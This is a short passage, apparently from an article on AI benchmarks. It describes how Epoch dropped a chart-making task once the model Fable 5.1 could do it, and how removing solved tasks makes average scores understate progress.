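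Some progress on benchmarks has nevertheless carried over to Epoch's daily work. Hong and colleagues removed one task from their test, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable one on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks once models can do them also makes the average score understate progress, because only the tasks that models still fail remain in the test.
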